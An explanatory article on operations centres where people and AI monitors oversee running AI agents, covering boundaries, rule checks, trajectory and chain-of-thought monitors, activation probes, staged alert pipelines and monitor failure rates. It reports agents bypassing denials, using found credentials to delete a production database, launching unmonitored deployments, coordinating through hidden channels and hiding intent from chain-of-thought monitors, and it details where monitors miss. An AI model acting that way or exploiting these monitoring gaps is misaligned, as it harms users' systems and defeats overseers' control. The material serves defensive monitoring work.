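# Operations centres where people and AI monitors watch over AI agents

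## What an operations centre for AI agents is

An operations centre for AI agents is the team, software and procedures an organisation uses to watch its running agents continuously and respond when one goes wrong. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools to run code, read and edit files, or send requests to other systems. Monitoring agents, which are AI systems that review the working agents' activity, raise and investigate alerts. Human responders review those alerts and can stop an agent's run. The idea is new, and according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), in July 2026 the infrastructure did not yet exist in any mature form for the number of agents that companies were deploying.

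### Why nobody can approve every step

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a task, writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought), and picks a tool and an input for it. Ordinary software executes this tool call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. The loop repeats until the task is done or the model stops with a question. The full record of one run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called its trajectory.

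The obvious safeguard is to have a person in that loop approve each call. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default. This is workable for one agent on a short task, but not at the scale some organisations have reached. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. At ten seconds each, approving a billion decisions would take roughly 17,000 people working full-time for a month. Anthropic is an extreme case, but other companies are moving the same way. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of model usage a day.

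People who review AI agents' actions lose attention long before their shift ends. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They had no data of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result while promoting the automated check, so a developer guarding a live database may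 well do better than 13.6%. The decline with repetition is harder to dismiss, because thousands of agents would generate many repetitive prompts.

### The two older models

In a network operations centre, or NOC, staff monitor whether systems are running. They follow measurements such as server load and error rates, and step in when a service slows down or fails. *Agentic Overwatch*, an essay by Shvartsman, a software manager who once spent some months in a NOC, describes staff watching thousands of live servers day and night. When a graph turned red, someone acknowledged the alert, a fix went out and the line settled. Every shift ended with a handover, in which the outgoing team told the incoming one what was running, what was fragile and what to do if it broke.

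MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes a security operations centre, or SOC, as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to security incidents. Analysts usually work in tiers, and according to Hexnode's *What are the 3 tiers of SOC?*, each tier has more responsibility for analysis and decisions than the one below. Typically, the first tier sorts incoming alerts and closes the false ones, the second investigates what remains, and the third takes the hardest cases. SOCs range from five people on daytime duty to round-the-clock facilities with dozens of analysts, according to Vectra AI's *SOC operations*. Analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% for those who experience burnout. A centre for agents that copied the tiers and filled them all with people would have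 the same problem, so most proposals give the lower tiers to monitoring agents.

### What changes when the thing watched picks its own actions

An operations centre for AI agents has to judge whether an action that an agent was technically able to take was one it was supposed to take. Monitoring servers or looking for intruders does not raise quite this question. A server does not choose what to do next. An intruder does, but it should not be in the system at all, so its presence is already evidence of a problem. An agent has been put there by the organisation and given valid access, yet nobody can precisely predict its actions, as Red Hat's *What is AgentOps?* points out.

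That judgement needs a boundary, a stated limit on what an agent may access, do, spend or communicate. Any action outside it counts as straying, whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four causes. An agent may be overeager and go further towards the user's goal than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers single out overeagerness as tricky to catch, because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving and there is no hostile reasoning to find.

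A case from OpenAI shows how the habits of the older centres can mislead. One of its agents was compiling publicly available data on medical spending. When it was denied access to the data by one route, it tried another and ended up getting into the Australian Medicare website. Engineers routinely design ordinary software to try again after an error, but Chetan Arora of Monash University argued in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that a refusal followed by an attempt along a different route should have been a red flag. Arora also argued that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against."

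*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an August 2025 essay in Understanding AI, argues that agents don't pose a new problem, because people have always delegated work to others whose aims might differ from their own. It argues that the familiar ways of supervising people will mostly carry over to agents, and that some will work even better. This seems right for the design of authority, since limited access, sign-off on large decisions and later audits all transfer. The analogy is weaker on pace, because no manager has staff who make a billion decisions a month. The essay's author grew tired of approving commands that were often hard to understand, and began giving Claude Code blanket permission for many of them.

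### One alert from start to finish

In this invented example, a company runs 4,000 agents. One of them, a coding agent, is assigned to update a software library in the invoicing program and run the tests in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for trying out changes. The tests need a database, but the agent's login to it fails. The agent searches the configuration files, finds an access token that another team left there, and uses it at 14:02. The token gives the agent access to the live billing system. No system reports an error, because the token is valid.

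A monitoring agent compares the new tool calls with the task and raises an alert at 14:04 because the agent has used a credential that its task did not require. A second monitoring agent picks up the alert and reads the whole trajectory from the first instruction. It also checks the telemetry (records made by the surrounding systems, such as access logs), which does not depend on the agent's own account of events. The logs show that the agent has read three billing tables and changed nothing. None of the files it opened contains planted instructions, and its chain of thought describes a workaround for the failed login. Overeagerness is the likely explanation, but the access is still open, so the second monitoring agent passes the case and the evidence to a person.

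The responder reads the summary, checks two of the log entries and pauses the run at 14:09, which keeps the agent's state available for inspection. The time to response, measured from when the agent began to stray to the first effective action, is seven minutes. The responder then has the token revoked, asks the engineer who started the task what the agent needed, and learns that the test login had expired. The company issues a new test login, removes the token from the shared files, and writes down for the first time that agents may use only the credentials issued for their task, and then the run resumes.

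Each part of this has a real counterpart. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a similar chain of review at OpenAI, in which reviewer models examine reasoning and tool use, investigating agents can read the full transcript, and human responders receive the cases that may need intervention.

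The second monitoring agent is there because most of the first one's alerts can be false when straying is rare. Coverage is the share of agent activity that is monitored at all. Within that activity, recall is the share of real straying that a monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. When Anthropic tested its automated check for Claude Code, the check caught 83% of 52 real overeager actions and wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor with those rates reads a million actions, of which 100 are straying. It flags 83 of the 100, along with about 4,000 harmless actions, so its precision is about 2%. A responder who received these alerts directly would open about fifty cases for each real one.

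### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when an agent's action waits for their approval, and "on the loop" when the agent acts by itself while they watch and can step in. The responder in the invented case is on the loop.

Individual users drift from the first arrangement towards the second as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions and found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest in oversight, which is plausible. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction,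 so the interruptions are mostly steering and are weak evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous action in time.

A responder on shift watches strangers' agents and, unlike a developer watching their own, doesn't already know what each agent was asked to do. Shvartsman would therefore have every developer hand over a short runbook with each agent, stating what normal looks like, how things can fail and what the responder may do about it.

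The two arrangements can coexist. Red Hat recommends keeping human sign-off for high-stakes actions such as deleting files or spending money. An organisation can require sign-off for a few types of action like these while its centre supervises everything else with humans on the loop.

### Controls that block in advance

On-the-loop supervision works only if supervisors can respond before the harm is done. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume, which erased the production database and the backups. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching on a computer, but the whole incident took nine seconds,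 too fast for any responder to stop it. A token with narrower powers or a confirmation step before deletion could have prevented the loss.

Such controls are separate from the centre. Permissions fix in advance which tools, files and accounts an agent can use. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, and so how much damage it can do. Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with critics who would rely on these controls alone and drop monitoring, because "constraints alone assume you can predict failures". Constraints also need upkeep. Anthropic's engineers found sandboxing safe but laborious, since every new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. An organisation with many agents will want hard blocks on fast, irreversible actions and a centre to watch for unforeseen misbehaviour.

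In practice the two overlap. Anthropic screens every action on its internal platform before it happens, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The screening is a gate and the later review is a centre's work, but the same kind of model can do both. A centre's findings can also lead to changes in the permissions, as with the token in the invented case.

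### An unsettled name

The terminology is not settled. Shvartsman uses "agent operations centre", as does Fusion5's *The Agent Operations Centre Whitepaper*; others prefer "command centre". GetVocal, which makes AI agents for customer service, sells a "Control Center" where supervisors can take over conversations and approve agents' requests, according to Smart Customer Service's *GetVocal Introduces Control Center*. Red Hat's "AgentOps" is a set of tools and practices. The "control plane" in IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* is broader than an operations centre because it also deploys agents, routes requests to them and enforces their permissions.

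Much of this writing comes from companies that sell the products they describe. Their pages are useful for learning what a product is meant to do, but they are poor evidence that it works, because neither IBM nor Red Hat gives a recall figure or a response time. Shvartsman has no such product to sell, but the essay is a proposal and contains no results from a working centre.

An organisation faces the same four questions whatever it calls its centre. It has to decide how to design the centre, including which decisions stay with people, and what the centre should watch. It needs a way to detect when an agent strays, even though most of the agent's actions look like ordinary work. It also has to decide how the monitoring should apply to its own staff, because an agent's trajectory includes the instructions of the employee who started it.

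## What the centre watches for and how it detects straying

In the invented case, the invoicing agent broke a rule that nobody had written down. The monitoring agent still raised an alert because it could compare the invoicing agent's calls with its assigned task. Simpler monitors can't do that and need rules written beforehand in a form that a program can apply, so designing a centre starts with setting its boundaries.

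### Writing a boundary that a machine can check

An employee can understand "keep away from customer data", but a program can't apply that rule until someone lists which tables hold customer data and which operations count as going near them. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), software can enforce a rule with certainty only if the rule is written in a formal language with precise meanings, and such rules usually also refer to a well-defined list of possible actions. Phone operating systems have such a list because apps can reach the camera or the contacts only through a fixed set of requests. There is no such list for an agent with a command line, because it can write and run new programs.

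One way to detect straying is to check an agent's actions where they have to pass through other software. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), checks the messages that agents send to tools and to each other. Its rules limit which functions an agent may call, with which arguments and how many times, and a compiler turns them into tests on the fields of each message. A rule for the invoicing agent might allow it to call the database tool only with the staging server's address, and at most 500 times.

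Boundaries for agents fall into roughly five kinds, shown here with example rules for the same agent.

| Kind of boundary | Example rule | What a monitor needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Read and write the staging database and no other | The address in the call and a list of permitted addresses |
| Task scope | Do only what updating and testing the library requires | The user's request and a judgement about what it covers |
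| Conduct | Never report that a test passed if it failed or did not run | The agent's report and the test log |
| Time and spending | Stop after four hours or $50 of model usage | A clock and a meter |
| Communication | Exchange messages only with the engineer who set the task and with agents working on it, over the logged channel | The sender, the recipient and the channel |

Ordinary software can check access, spending and most communication. Task scope and conduct require someone or something to interpret what the agent did.

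*Sapien* (2026) describes a way to turn part of the task scope into fixed rules. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task. An enforcer then checks every tool call against the policy and returns any refusal to the agent so that it can correct itself. Because the policy is written before the agent opens any file or web page, instructions planted there cannot influence it. The policy may still not match what the user meant, because requests in ordinary language are ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats checking the translation from request to policy as an open problem.

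Anthropic writes the rules for Claude Code in prose and has a model apply them. More than twenty of the default rules block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logging, running code from unknown sources and pushing changes past review. An organisation can describe which domains, servers and code repositories belong to it. Until it does, the model treats only the repository the agent is working in as trusted.

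OpenAI's test categories are a useful check on the five kinds. The system cards for its GPT-6.2 models, as OpenAI describes them, cover these failures:

- circumventing restrictions, by bypassing an explicit denial or attacking infrastructure outside the task
- misleading users, by concealing or misrepresenting an obstacle that prevented the model from finishing
- taking improper actions, such as destroying things, exposing sensitive data or exceeding permissions
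- unauthorised coordination, which means carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- violating behavioural requirements, meaning the principles in the company's Model Spec, its document on how models should behave

None of these concerns time or spending, perhaps because a meter can cut off an agent that overspends without anyone judging its behaviour. Failure rates from such tests don't carry over directly to a centre, since models may recognise a test. OpenAI found that models that strongly tended to reason about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

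### Fixed rules on tool calls and network traffic

A fixed rule checks a proposed tool call and its arguments, or the address of a network connection, and can block the action before it happens. It always gives the same answer for the same input. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a single call from checks on the history of calls. A history check could forbid an agent that has read the payroll table from sending anything outside the company, even though its permissions allow each action separately.

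Fixed rules miss actions that nobody thought to forbid and effects that occur beyond the point where the rules are applied. For example, a rule on tool calls can check the command that starts a script but may not cover what the script does. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore moves the rules into the operating system, which handles every file and process however the agent reached it. On its benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four other approaches, and it added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads.

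Network records show which address a machine contacted and how much data it sent, but usually not the content, because most connections are encrypted. A total ban is the easiest network rule to check, because any connection to an outside address is a violation. Training without live internet access would be such a rule, and according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company considers it responsible to train frontier models this way.

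Fixed rules cost very little to run. Most of the expense is the staff time spent writing and updating them as tools and tasks change.

### Comparison with an agent's usual behaviour

One method builds a profile from an agent's past runs and flags departures from it. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the agent's tool calls, which a network gateway can record. A centre can therefore use it on a bought-in agent whose supplier keeps the prompts and reasoning confidential. Such a profile could catch an invoicing agent that starts reading personnel files, even if no rule mentions them.

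The weakness of looking for unusual behaviour is that it can flag legitimate work and miss straying. A new assignment makes an agent behave unusually for good reasons, and an agent that has exceeded its permissions since its first day has a profile in which that is normal. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters. Its first design averaged the steps of each trajectory and looked for statistical outliers. Its F1 score (2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, R is recall and 1 is a perfect score) stayed below 0.70, because averaging hid a few odd steps among many ordinary ones. A second design compared each trajectory with the task it was meant to carry out and scored about 0.82, but it remained brittle when the format of the trajectories changed.

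Profiles take few resources to run once built. But an organisation needs records of past runs to build one, and will probably have to rebuild it whenever it changes the agent's model or gives the agent a new kind of work.

### A model that reads the trajectory and the chain of thought

A monitoring agent can read the request, the tool calls and the reasoning, and judge them much as a person would. It can catch breaches of conduct that leave no trace in a network log, such as a false report about a test. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models which cheated on coding tasks often stated their plan in their chain of thought, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", and that another model could flag this.

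Monitoring a model's reasoning works only as long as the reasoning stays informative. When OpenAI penalised a model in training for thoughts that revealed an intent to misbehave, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to leave its intent out of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore advised against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It now uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

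A monitor can perform worse when it has more to read. Anthropic's check for Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its engineers removed the agent's explanations because these might persuade the monitor that a bad action was fine, and tool results because they might contain planted instructions. Putting both back lowered performance on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the check then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This type of monitor can't detect a harmful intention behind a harmless-looking action, so Anthropic regards it as a complement to reading the chain of thought.

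*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Half the samples contained misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart for the same request. The weakest monitors missed around 70% of the misbehaviour and the best missed less than 10%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Breaches of safety and permission rules were the easiest category to detect. Asking the monitor to quote its evidence further reduced misses in that category, but false alarms rose sharply.

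A centre that trains its own monitor on past cases may make it worse at catching other kinds of problem. In the same study, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to zero. But on code that exploited loopholes in its instructions, the miss rate rose to 86%. The samples were questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems, mostly shorter and simpler than a long agent run, so the results are a better guide to how monitors differ than to the miss rate a centre should expect.

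### Activation probes

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest form is linear:

flag if w·h + b > t

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, often several thousand numbers, and w holds one weight for each activation. Engineers fit the weights to labelled examples so that the score is high when the behaviour is present. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b shifts the score up or down, and t is the threshold. In a toy model with three activations, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The products add up to 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, so the score is 0.6. The probe would flag this score with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 1.

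A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with a small fraction of the computation, and recommended them as a first filter. OpenAI uses them this way, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. To use probes, an organisation needs access to the activations, which customers who rent a model through its developer's interface generally don't have. A probe also gives a score without a reason, so a responder can't tell from the score what the agent did.

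A probe can rank cases well and still fail as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether a probe could predict if an agent that had just read planted instructions would carry them out. The probe scored an attempt in which the agent did so higher than one in which it did not about 92% of the time. Yet with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 19–20% in practice.

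This was a demanding test on a small model. Each case comprised ten attempts, and if even one safe attempt was flagged, the whole case counted as a false alarm. On two other datasets, monitors that combined activations with visible text did much better, catching 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% setting. Gao concludes that an operator has to test a probe at the threshold it will use, which seems right regardless of how one interprets the 38 cases.

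Repeated checks make the threshold harder to choose. If a monitor has a false alarm rate of p per check and an agent goes through n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, that chance is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. Checks on the same run are not independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher, but it can't exceed n times p. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that reviews an agent at every step.

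Gao also gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is no higher than 5%, an operator needs 59 such cases. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000.

### Correlation across sessions and agents

Suppose one agent exports a customer list to a shared folder, a second summarises everything in the folder, and a third emails the summary to a supplier. Each step fits that agent's task, but customer data has left the company, and a monitor that reads one trajectory at a time may never notice. Correlation means comparing records from many sessions to find connections between them, such as a file, account or credential that several agents used.

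*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three detector designs on 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. The first design judged each session separately. The second gave a model the full log of incoming messages, and the third gave the same model only the 50 messages that a ranking program scored as most significant.

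| Design | Attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary scenarios (of 14) | False alarms, suspicious-looking scenarios (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 0 | 3 |

Every attack in this set included at least one session that looked wrong by itself, so correlation couldn't find any extra attacks and only reduced false alarms. A harder set included 12 attacks with no such session. The monitor caught five of those when it read the full log and six when it read the 50 selected messages, so neither was reliable. In both sets, both forms of correlation missed the scenario in which agents coordinated tacitly. Azarafrooz attributes this to the design, since the evidence lay in the pattern between agents and the monitor saw only selected messages.

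All the readers used models from one family, and 54 scenarios are too few to give precise rates. The full-log design read about 51,000 tokens (word fragments) per scenario. A centre for thousands of agents couldn't give one model all the records, so it would have to choose which ones to compare, and a poor choice would miss the connection between related records.

### Why task scope is the hardest boundary

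Whether a command is appropriate depends on the task. Deleting a database is correct if the task is to retire it, but disastrous if the task is to speed it up. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. That role would have been appropriate for some tasks, but the automated check stopped the agent because the role didn't match the request.

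*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a monitor depends on knowing the request. The study used 100 trajectories from agents doing security testing, where the client states which systems the tester may touch. The tasks were designed so that the most direct way to reach the goal went outside the stated limit. Five professional testers labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls, and by majority vote 7.7% were out of scope. Eight models then judged every call before it ran, with five different amounts of context.

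When the judge models saw only a general policy and the proposed call, their median recall was 0.005, or one violation caught in every 200. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 0.60 and 0.94, depending on the model. Further context helped the best judge much less and made several others worse.

| Judge and what it read besides the general policy | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 calls |
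|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, nothing else | 0.00 | 0.00 | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2, the request | 0.79 | 0.40 | $1.38 |
| GLM-5.2, the request and earlier tool calls | 0.87 | 0.50 | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2, the full trajectory | 0.86 | 0.53 | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the request | 0.94 | 0.39 | $4.20 |

Among the models, GLM-5.2 with the full trajectory had the highest F1 score, 0.66. The human testers scored 0.78 on average when Caldwell and colleagues compared each one with the majority of the others. Even with all the context, these experts disagreed about the boundary on 12% of the calls, so no monitor can be expected to agree with them much more than they agree with each other. The models tested were those available in June 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

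Precision would be far lower if straying were rarer. When given the request and earlier calls, GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless calls. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, 100 straying actions in a million, it would flag 87 of them along with some 70,000 harmless ones. The 7% figure probably overstates false alarms in ordinary work, because Caldwell and colleagues chose tasks in which even harmless calls came close to the limit, whereas the 0.4% for Anthropic's check came from everyday work. Judging a billion calls a month at $3.22 per thousand would cost about $3.2 million a month.

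Even when the user's request is known, it can be unclear what it authorises. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but then wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't agreed to overwrite the repository's history. The engineers tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

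Many requests don't mention scope. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on 500 harmless tasks and counted how often they did things nobody had asked for. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) highlights the finding that the rate of such actions for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the experimenters removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. An explicit statement of scope therefore seems worth writing for its effect on the agent alone, and it also gives the monitor something definite to check the agent's actions against.

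Checking only finished work is a poor substitute for watching agents as they work, because it misses violations in runs where the agent never submits an answer. *ScopeBench* (2026), which comes from the same line of security tests, found 331 additional violations in such runs. It also found that models of very similar ability differed considerably in how well they kept to scope, so an organisation can't assume that a more capable agent needs less watching.

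A judge that reviews a run after it ends has an easier job because it can check what changed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a model judged full trajectories together with evidence about the state of the system afterwards. It agreed with a human annotator on 97% of the labels for unauthorised behaviour in a sample of 100, though this figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The result is encouraging for audits but less so for live intervention, because a verdict at the end of a run comes too late to prevent the action.

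### What only a view of the whole ecosystem shows

Some signals don't appear in any single agent's trajectory. One is work split among agents, as with the customer list. Another is an improvised message channel. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news article in Spanish, reports that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident coordinated through an improvised message board inside a package manager, which is a system for storing and distributing software components. One agent's record would show only that it had stored and fetched some files. The warning sign is many agents with unrelated tasks using the same place to write and read. To find it, a centre needs telemetry from the shared system as well as the agents' records.

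When an agent starts a subagent, the instructions it gives look like a user's request to a monitor that sees only the subagent, so everything the subagent does appears authorised. To address this, Anthropic's monitor compares the delegated task with what the user originally asked for before the subagent starts work. When the results come back, the monitor reviews the subagent's full history in case planted instructions took it over while it was working.

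The new agent may also have no monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI several times saw an agent launch a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitors still covered the agent that launched it, so a dashboard of that agent's activity would have looked complete. A centre can look for such gaps by regularly comparing the list of running workloads with the list of monitored ones.

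That comparison requires a list of what is running. The system in *AI Trust OS* (2026) builds one from the activity records that AI systems send to the organisation's logging tools. It checks each source against the official register, and if a source isn't there, it creates an entry marked as pending review and prompts an administrator to register it properly. This method finds only systems that already send records, so it may miss an agent that an employee has installed on a laptop.

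In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for agents of this kind on Windows computers. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because an ordinary installer or an administrator's script also connects to a remote service and runs commands. Their detector checks the service a program connects to against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It combines this with evidence from settings files, installed software and the computer's record of past programs.

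The detector was tested on 12 artificial agents, along with ordinary programs that behaved in the same way but connected to services without AI. Two rules based on behaviour flagged all the ordinary programs, while the detector flagged none of them and found each agent in most of the five repeated runs. However, an agent that ran only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three, and the test ran on a single workstation. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so scanning more often would be practical. When the detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and doesn't block anything.

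An organisation with unlisted agents can't calculate its coverage, because it doesn't know the total amount of agent activity. A centre that reports 100% coverage may be counting only the agents it knows about.

Australia has made ecosystem-level monitoring a formal requirement for its public service. The Australian Government has published an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard for AI, and statement AGT.8 deals with ongoing monitoring. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, and must monitor the agentic system as a whole. The examples of what this may include cover most of the signals described above:

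- whether an agent keeps to its goals, rules and permitted scope
- unexpected patterns of behaviour
- the sequence of actions and the interactions between agents
- misuse or poisoning of tools, and unauthorised access to an agent's memory
- conflicts between agents
- processor load, token use and delays

Under criterion AGT.8.2, agencies should establish a "control tower", a central layer that shows which agents are running and their risks, costs and compliance. It may also collect data in real time, keep audit trails, and recommend or automate the response to an incident. Agencies must monitor continuously, but the control tower is only a recommendation. AGT.8 sets no minimum recall or maximum response time, so its wording would allow an agency to comply with a monitor that misses most straying.

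## How the work is divided between people and monitoring agents

A centre can arrange its monitors in stages. A cheap, over-sensitive monitor reads every run, more careful and expensive ones read only the runs it flags, and people read the runs that are still flagged after that. With the cheap monitor alone, there would be too many false alarms for people to read, and the careful monitors would cost too much to run on everything.

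### Cheap monitors first, people last

A false alarm at stage one does little harm because a later stage can dismiss it, but a miss is final because no later stage receives the run. Engineers therefore have reason to set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, two Llama 3.1 models often flagged harmless samples, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast rarely did. A model that often flags harmless work could suit stage one if it also misses little, and one that rarely does so could suit a later stage.

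In *StepShield* (2026), a pattern-matching program settled 74.2% of the agent steps in the test set and passed the rest to a language model. This cost about 75% less than having the language model judge every step. Raising the share of rogue runs from 1% to 20% only increased the share of steps passed on from 25.1% to 26.9%, so the cost depends mostly on how many steps the program passes on during ordinary work. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a step that the program wrongly clears never reaches the language model.

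Without filtering, alerts often go unread. According to surveys cited in *AgentSOC* (2026), the security centres of large companies receive over 100,000 alerts a day, and analysts leave nearly 70% of them uninvestigated. If analysts picked the other 30% at random, a monitor with 95% recall would have an effective recall of less than 29%.

### The arithmetic of three stages

Let π be the share of runs that stray, r the monitor's recall and f its false alarm rate. Then

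precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The top line is the share of all runs that the monitor correctly flags, and the bottom line is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

In this invented example, a company has 1,000,000 runs a day, and 10 of them stray seriously. Stage one has 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, stage two has 90% and 2%, and stage three has 95% and 5%. The last column shows how long people would need to read each stage's flags at ten minutes per flag.

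| Stage | Runs it reads | Runs it flags | Real cases among them | Precision | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000,000 | 20,009 | 9.5 | 0.05% | 3,335 hours |
| Two | 20,009 | 409 | 8.6 | 2.1% | 68 hours |
| Three | 409 | 28 | 8.1 | 29% | 4.7 hours |

People receive about 28 alerts a day, of which about 8 are real. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. The proportion of real cases, π, rises from 1 in 100,000 at stage one to about 1 in 2,100 at stage two and 1 in 48 at stage three. This is why stage three can have the highest false alarm rate and still produce alerts worth a person's time.

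A single monitor that sent people only 20 false alarms a day would need a false alarm rate of 0.002%. By Gao's formula, an operator would need about 150,000 independent harmless cases to confirm that rate.

Running the cheapest checks first also keeps the cost down. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent at stage one, five cents at stage two and two dollars at stage three. A day's monitoring then costs about $2,800. Applying the two-dollar check to every run would cost $2 million.

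In the invented example, people read about one flag in 700, but the share can be smaller in practice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 50 or so cases people read each week at Anthropic come from roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000.

### What the sum leaves out

Multiplying the rates assumes that the stages make mistakes independently, but monitors built on similar models may make the same ones. If stage two misreads the same harmless runs as stage one, such as security tests that look like attacks, it might pass on 20% of stage one's false alarms instead of 2%. People would then receive about 208 alerts a day, still only 8 of them real, and would need 35 hours to read them.

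Shared misses don't lower the overall recall of stages arranged in a row. If the three monitors' misses overlapped completely, overall recall would be 90%, the same as the weakest stage. But shared misses remove most of the benefit of a backup. Two monitors with 95% and 90% recall that both read every run would together miss 0.5% of straying if they erred independently, and 5% if their misses overlapped completely.

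The other limit is that nobody sees the cases the centre misses. In the example, it misses nearly two real cases a day, half a case at stage one and the rest later. A random check of 5% of the unflagged runs would include one of the cases missed at stage one about every 40 days. That check would require reading about 49,000 runs a day, which is far too many for people, and a monitor similar to the one at stage one might clear the missed case again.

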